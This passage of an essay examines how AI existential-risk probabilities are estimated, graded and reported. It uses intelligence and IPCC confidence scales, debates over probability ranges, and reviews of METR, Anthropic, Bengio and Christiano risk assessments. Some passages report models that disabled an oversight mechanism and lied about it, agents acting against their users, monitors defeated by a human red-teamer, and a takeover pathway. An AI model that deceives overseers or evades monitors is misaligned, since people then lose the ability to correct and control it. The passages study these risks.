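| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

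Neither scale suits very small risks. Under ICD 203, Carlsmith's original 5.1% is "very unlikely", while 4.9% would be "almost no chance". The superforecasters' 0.21% is below the bottom of the scale. Friedman and Zeckhauser made a similar complaint about an earlier intelligence scale, on which a "remote" chance could mean one in ten or one in a million.

ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that senior readers had found such sentences confusing. It also found that all guidance on choosing a confidence level emphasized the quality of sources, but only some also covered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception.

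ODNI also requires analysts to state any assumption that is the "linchpin" of an argument and explain what follows if it is wrong. It also forbids them from avoiding a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of error. An intelligence analyst can therefore report a likelihood with low confidence where an IPCC author would have to leave the number out.

Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, did something like this in 2007 when he told President George W. Bush that a Syrian nuclear reactor was "of course" part of a weapons program, but that he could say so only with low confidence because his analysts had not found the program's other parts. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount that Bush decided not to strike because his policy on preemptive attacks required an imminent threat. Bush might have chosen differently if Hayden had reported only how likely he thought a weapons program was.

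In this style, a summary of Carlsmith's original estimate might read: "An existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 is very unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on how people would respond to a crisis that nobody has observed." The analyst would then state the key assumption, a 40% chance that trillion-dollar damage grows into human disempowerment, and add that changing it to 5% would lower the total to 0.6%, while changing it to 95% would raise the total to 12%.

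### Grading the six premises

The grades in this table are the author's own, made by applying the IPCC's method to the evidence available in December 2026. Neither the IPCC nor Carlsmith has endorsed them.

| Premise | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Robust, since evaluators can measure most of the relevant abilities | High | High |
| Incentives | Robust, since companies already build and sell planning agents | High | High |
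| Alignment difficulty | Medium, since tests and incidents involve only existing systems | Medium | Medium |
| Power-seeking | Medium for the conduct, limited for a trillion dollars of damage | Low | Low |
| Disempowerment | Limited to arguments, exercises and loose comparisons | Low | None assigned |
| Catastrophe | Limited, and partly a question of values | Medium | None assigned |

The agreement ratings draw on the credences of Carlsmith, his reviewers and the superforecasters. Some of them doubted in 2021 that companies would build such systems, so the ratings for the first two premises also reflect what has happened since.

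Disempowerment gets no confidence level because the evidence about it is limited and agreement is low. Catastrophe also gets none, because Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to assign a confidence level when a quantity is ambiguous or when nobody can measure what determines it.

Other people could reasonably grade some premises differently. Someone who thinks the cooperation among OpenAI's agents in July is highly relevant to disempowerment might rate that evidence as medium, which would allow a confidence level of low. Someone who gives more weight to Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty would rate agreement on that premise lower.

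An author who followed the IPCC's rules strictly could give single probabilities only for the possibility and incentives premises, and so couldn't multiply the probabilities of all six premises to get an overall probability. That would avoid overstating what anyone knows, but it would leave a government with little information to act on. Mastrandrea and colleagues partly address this by asking authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, in numbers if possible and in words otherwise.

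### Giving a range

Another option is to give a range of probabilities. Some philosophers and statisticians think this is the only honest way to express a belief based on very little evidence. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) quotes the statistician Peter Walley, who held that such beliefs should be indeterminate to reflect the lack of information.

A person's belief can be represented as a set of probabilities. The standard way to learn from evidence, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is then to update every member of the set. Suppose someone's range for disempowerment is 5% to 95%, and they see evidence that is 4.5 times as likely if disempowerment is coming as if it isn't. Their range becomes 19% to 99%. Someone completely open-minded, with a range from 0% to 100%, could not learn from any such evidence, because Bayes'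 rule never moves a probability of exactly 0% or 100% and their range would stay the same.

The usual objection is that a wide range gives no guidance. With Carlsmith's other credences, a range of 5% to 95% for disempowerment gives a total risk between 0.6% and 12%. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss. It is worth buying if the risk is above 1%, and the range includes values above and below that.

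Elga argues that anyone who defends ranges must explain how to act on them, and that no acceptable explanation exists. Suppose someone's range for a claim is 10% to 80%. They can take a bet that pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, and then a second bet that pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet has an expected loss at one end of the range, so a rule that lets people refuse any such bet would let them refuse both. Someone with a single probability would always take at least one.

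In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler replies that Elga has not established his case. The economist Charles Manski argues that elementary decision theory can guide reasonable policy choices based on ranges. One decision rule, minimax regret, selects the option whose worst mistake is smallest. Buying the safeguard wastes $0.4 billion on average if the risk is 0.6%, while refusing it costs $11 billion on average if the risk is 12%, so the rule favors buying.

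This is a good answer to the claim that ranges give no guidance, but the guidance depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the upper end were 1.2%, the worst mistake from refusing would be only $0.2 billion, and the rule would favor refusing. Whoever gives the most extreme credible estimate could therefore decide the result. Ranges are most useful when every value in them leads to the same decision. In this example, anyone whose estimate falls within the range should buy a safeguard that costs less than $0.6 billion and refuse one that costs more than $12 billion.

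Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range always implies a single number. If a decision maker knows only that the chance is between 40% and 80%, and has no reason to favor any part of that range, they should act as if it were 60%. This works less well when one end of the range is many times the other. The ordinary midpoint between 0.6% and 12% is about 6%, but the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 3%. The range alone doesn't determine which to use, so an analyst who favors one should say so.

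### Should governments use these numbers at all?

Some critics think governments should ignore these probabilities however carefully analysts label them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the case in more detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but argue that these ones have no adequate basis in past cases or theory. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and they think nobody can check how good it is.

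Their reason is partly mathematical. One forecaster might report the true probability of every event, while another does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, telling which forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and around a trillion with another. Someone could therefore greatly exaggerate rare risks without it showing in their record.

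This weakens a common defense of such forecasts. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the essay, argues that probabilities make people accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Forecasts of AI milestones can be checked this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support making them. But a good record on milestones doesn't show whether someone's 5% estimate for an AI takeover should have been 0.05%.

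They also argue on grounds of legitimacy that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that this justification shouldn't rely on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing open AI models, for instance, would burden companies and users because of a risk that nobody can demonstrate.

The main reply is that policymakers who refuse to give a number still make an implicit judgment about likelihood. Suppose a restriction would cost $100 billion and eliminate a risk of losing $100 trillion. A government that rejects it as not worth the cost is treating the risk as less than 0.1%, whether or not it publishes a figure. Aryeh Englander makes a related point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, AI Snake Oil. He asks how, if the uncertainty is so great, they can be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and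 likely to increase existential risk.

The reply works against anyone who thinks that leaving out the number makes a decision neutral, but it works less well against the argument about legitimacy. A jury can acquit someone it believes is probably guilty because the evidence isn't good enough. A government could likewise reject a restriction because the evidence falls short of the proof it requires, without assuming the risk is tiny. Publishing a likelihood with a separate confidence level would make that reasoning easier to follow, because officials could say that they accept the 5% but find the evidence too weak to justify restricting anyone's freedom.

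Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that the more extraordinary an intervention is, the stronger the justification it needs. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it targets harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They would rather governments invest in resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

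Preferring resilience doesn't require a probability of catastrophe, since much of the work to build it would be worthwhile even if the risk were small. But the essay is about people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and its case for resilience depends partly on society being able to recover from harm, which it couldn't do after permanent disempowerment. Someone who prefers resilience to restrictions for that risk too must think people would probably contain the damage before it became permanent. Carlsmith put that probability at 60%, and the superforecasters put it at 95%.

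## Do published estimates disclose what rests on theory alone?

Nobody can judge how well supported a 5% estimate is unless the people who published it describe their evidence. Five checks help readers find out whether they did:

- Outcome: does the author define what would happen, and by when?
- Steps: does the author break the figure or conclusion into parts?
- Evidence: does the author identify which parts have direct evidence?
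- Sensitivity: does the author show how the total would change if an untested part changed?
- Confidence: does the author report the quality of the evidence separately from the likelihood, as the IPCC and ODNI require?

These checks measure disclosure, not accuracy. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% and Kokotajlo's of 65% both come with credences for all six of Carlsmith's premises, but they are so far apart that at least one is badly wrong.

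### Premise chains and panel medians

Carlsmith states his outcome and steps clearly, setting a date of 2070, defining disempowerment, and giving a credence for each premise. He discusses the evidence for the premises at length but doesn't separate those that could be tested from those that couldn't. He varied all six credences together and got a range of 1% to 40%, which doesn't isolate the effect of the disempowerment step. Readers can calculate that effect from his published credences, but they can't do so for his 2022 update, which gave no new ones.

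The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel defines its outcome precisely and gives separate medians for slow and rapid AI progress, so readers can see how much the pace matters. The published rationales also show that forecasters mainly disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to meet that definition, but the institute published no probability for that step. Panels can collect such numbers, as Good Judgment did when it asked superforecasters to forecast each of Carlsmith's premises separately.

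A careful definition can also get lost when others republish an estimate. In its September 2026 article on how AI could kill everyone, Axios printed a chart of experts' estimates of "catastrophic harm" between 2025 and 2030, the highest being 21.5%. The estimates come from the MIT study that counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. A reader could easily mistake 21.5% in an article about extinction for the chance that everyone dies.

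### An international assessment with no probability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it would be "extremely costly or impossible". This definition is broader than permanent disempowerment because it includes the "extremely costly" cases, which people could still reverse. It is also narrower in one respect, because the section on loss of control leaves out cases where people hand over decisions until they depend on AI. A separate section on human autonomy covers some of these cases.

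Bengio and colleagues say such a scenario would be possible if AI systems had sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. They report that when researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. But they caution that systems don't consistently show such abilities in real use, and that models that behave this way in the laboratory usually fail in basic ways or get caught.

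To their credit, they also state directly that there is "still insufficient evidence" to determine whether and how today's capabilities and tendencies would scale to a loss of control. This gap concerns the assumption about more capable systems, which has no row of its own in Carlsmith's argument. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so it doesn't include the incidents of 2026.

Bengio and colleagues' section on loss of control gives no probability or date. They describe a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", which would fit a 0.1% chance as well as a 20% chance. Leaving out a single number is defensible for a document with advisers from more than 30 countries, because the experts disagree and an average would hide their disagreement. But they did include forecasts of AI capabilities, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and they could have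 printed the range of expert estimates for loss of control too.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assesses the agents inside four leading AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 incidents in the report where agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In its summary, METR divides the problem into what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether an attempt could succeed given the companies' safeguards. It lists the evidence for each part and says it gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and to artificial demonstrations of misalignment.

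In one test of the safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat, since the most advanced models still reason in ordinary language when a task is hard. Because METR gives this reason, a reader can see that a model able to plan an attack without writing its reasoning down would overturn the conclusion.

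METR's main conclusions are about rogue deployments, and its summary does not estimate whether one would grow into disempowerment. METR looks only months ahead and uses words like "plausibly" instead of percentages. This keeps the conclusions close to the evidence, but a reader who wants to know the chance of a permanent catastrophe would need to supply the rest of the argument.

### What Anthropic claims about its models

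Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its misalignment case on eight claims. These include the claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, and that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic is somewhat likely to prevent it from causing catastrophic harm.

That last claim is useful because it covers the case where the earlier one is wrong. Suppose "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that the last claim is false. The chance of catastrophic harm by this route is at most 5% × 40%, or 2%. If the chance of hidden misalignment were 20%, the limit would rise to 8%. Anthropic states its claims in words, so readers have to choose the percentages themselves, but they can see which claims to multiply.

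Anthropic supports its judgment that misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment. From each line alone, it rates misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger judgment is reasonable if they are at least partly independent. But a model very good at hiding its aims could defeat the alignment assessment, and similar earlier models could have done the same, which would undermine both the assessment and the experience with earlier models.

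A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to increased uncertainty after the summer's incidents. A risk rating can validly reflect confidence as well as likelihood. Suppose a company is 99% sure that its model has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk is 10%. The overall risk is 0.11%. If the company becomes only 95% sure, the overall risk rises to 0.51%, even though it still thinks the model is probably safe. Readers of the new rating can't tell how much of the change comes from reduced confidence like this.

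When Anthropic assessed the risk from AI that conducts research and development on its own, it stated the level of risk separately from its confidence in that assessment. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that the company still called this risk low in August but said it was less confident than before.

The outside checks on these reports vary in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic's report also contains a review by Claude, which is of limited use for judging whether Claude models are hiding something.

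### Why limit a claim to the current model?

A company that makes claims only about existing models can avoid much of the problem with untested steps, because evaluators can run the model, test the monitors and look for signs of misalignment. The company also doesn't need to estimate the probability of disempowerment. If a model has at most a 0.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, its chance of disempowering humanity through that harm can't exceed 0.5%, however likely the later steps are. This is a sound way to argue that a risk is low, and I would rather see a company do this than guess at the behavior of a system it hasn't built.

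But such a claim no longer applies once there is a new model. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, listing as a limitation that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic also applied its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models that fell within a specified scope. This gives readers some information about future models without assuming that all of them will resemble the current ones.

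Small risks can also add up across releases. Suppose a company releases four models a year for five years, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 9.5%. The company could truthfully rate every model as low risk even though most people would find the total risk of its plan alarming. Reports on single models don't give this total or cover other companies' releases.

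An overall risk estimate can be harder to follow when it is published as updates. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November system card presents its alignment risk update as a "delta", or change from earlier assessments. This avoids repetition, but readers need the older documents to reconstruct the argument.

METR thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second such company-wide exercise, from August to October 2026. METR also proposes measuring how much AI is speeding up each developer's own research. This would help people judge how quickly today's assessment will go out of date, though it would not show what a future model will do.

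### The public warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that he and others believed AI could kill all humans, and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Maxwell reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. His figure is a forecast about future models, so it is compatible with Anthropic's ratings, which concern existing ones.

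Hubinger's estimate has a clear outcome and period, but he gave no steps or upper limit. He also didn't say whether the estimate includes people deliberately using AI to kill, though his comment about alignment suggests he mainly had misaligned systems in mind.

Some of the coverage changed what Hubinger had said. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" under its headline and "within the next decade" in the article, which could mean 2030 or 2036. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon and applies Coxon's deadline to it, though the article attributes the number correctly. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, so the headline would more than double the risk for that period. Maxwell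 quotes the post in full, but her introduction adds the condition "without proper safeguards".

Paul Christiano published his warning the next day. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he describes a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and explains how it could happen:

1. AI systems take over AI research, perhaps within months and perhaps only after several years.
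2. Better systems then do better research, and this feedback produces superintelligence.
3. Training that rewards agents for getting as much reward as they can leads them to undermine human control.
4. People permanently lose control, and most of them could die.

He calls the evidence that the feedback would be strong enough "very uncertain", and says recent incidents suggest that the danger from training is more than theoretical. For the last step he gives only his expectation. In a footnote he estimates the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and adds that this is "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates". Few people who publish such numbers disclose this much, though he doesn't give a probability for each step.

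Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presents Christiano as backing a warning about extinction. A warning about permanent loss of control is similar but not the same, because such a loss could leave many people alive.

In November, Christiano said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, treats this as an estimate of about 10%, two and a half times Christiano's September figure of 4%. That may be right, since Christiano also said the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. But his remark would also fit an estimate of 4% if he was thinking in ratios, because 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

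The interview also lets us estimate a step he had left out, which is how likely a superintelligence would be to take over once built. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence arriving that soon. If a takeover in that time would require superintelligence, a 10% risk implies that a newly built one would take over about 30% of the time, and a 4% risk implies about 12%. These figures are rough, because his overall risk may allow for a slowdown in AI development, while the one-in-three chance assumes there isn't one. Nobody can test this step, and a reader of the headline wouldn't know that the estimate included it.

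### How the sources compare

Other readers might grade some of these differently, particularly where the answer is "partly".

| Source | Outcome | Steps | Evidence | Sensitivity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Yes: "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" by 2070 | Yes: six premises | Partly: discussed, but not sorted by whether tests exist | Partly: varies all the premises together | Partly: in words |
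| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | Yes: more than 10% of people die, with three dates | No: but rationales identify the main dispute | No | Partly: slow and rapid progress | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | Partly: control "extremely costly or impossible" to regain, no date | Yes: three factors | Yes: "insufficient evidence" about scaling | No total to change | Partly: calls the likelihood "unusually ambiguous" |
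| METR, *Frontier Risk Report* | Yes: a "rogue deployment" in early 2026 | Yes: ability, motive and safeguards | Yes: listed for each part | Partly: conclusion depends on readable reasoning | Partly: says which evidence it discounted |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Partly: catastrophic harm from particular models, no date | Yes: eight claims | Yes: four lines on hidden misalignment | Partly: a claim for the case where misalignment exists | Partly: clearer for automated research than for alignment |
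| Hubinger's post, quoted by Maxwell | Yes: "kill all humans" in "the next decade" | No | No | No | No |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Yes: "irreversible loss of control", over one and three years | Partly: in words | Partly: calls some of it "very uncertain" | No | Yes: "not a claim to have a model" |

None of the published estimates fully passes the sensitivity check, from which readers would learn the most about untested steps. An author who has already published a credence for every step could meet it by adding one sentence.

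### Is a bare figure dishonest?

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, calls Hubinger's post "wildly irresponsible". He argues that when somebody with Hubinger's title says 10%, the public takes it as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. By contrast, epidemiologists forecasting COVID-19 could study earlier outbreaks. Gold accepts that private credences can help people compare and update their beliefs, but he wants AI company employees to warn the public without giving numbers.

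He is right that many readers will overestimate the evidence behind the figure. His objection that Hubinger and Coxon each have less than a decade of professional experience is weaker, because thirty years in computing wouldn't give anyone a record of predicting extinction either. His remedy also has a drawback, because "AI could kill all humans" is true whether the speaker thinks the chance is one in a million or one in two, and people would want to respond very differently to those beliefs.

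The best defense of publishing a figure without a full argument is that it accurately reports what somebody believes. The public has good reason to want to know that the head of alignment science at a leading AI company puts the chance of extinction above 10%, even if he can't prove it. Coxon complained that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press while expressing fear in private. If they do, asking insiders to publish a full argument or say nothing would leave the public knowing less about what they think.

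A short statement can also rely on reasoning that its author has published elsewhere. Christiano wrote out his main reasons in September. In the 99-minute interview with Patel, he described a concrete scenario and said that no current approach to alignment had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. It would be unfair to expect all of that in a headline or post, where a link would often be enough. But a statement can rely on such reasoning only if readers can find it and it concerns the same outcome and period as the estimate.

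Stating confidence takes even less space. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, put the risk at 10% to 20% in an August interview with CNN and said anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Someone who shares Hubinger's view could write in a post, "I think there's a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036. That's my own judgment, and it depends on how systems nobody has built yet would behave."
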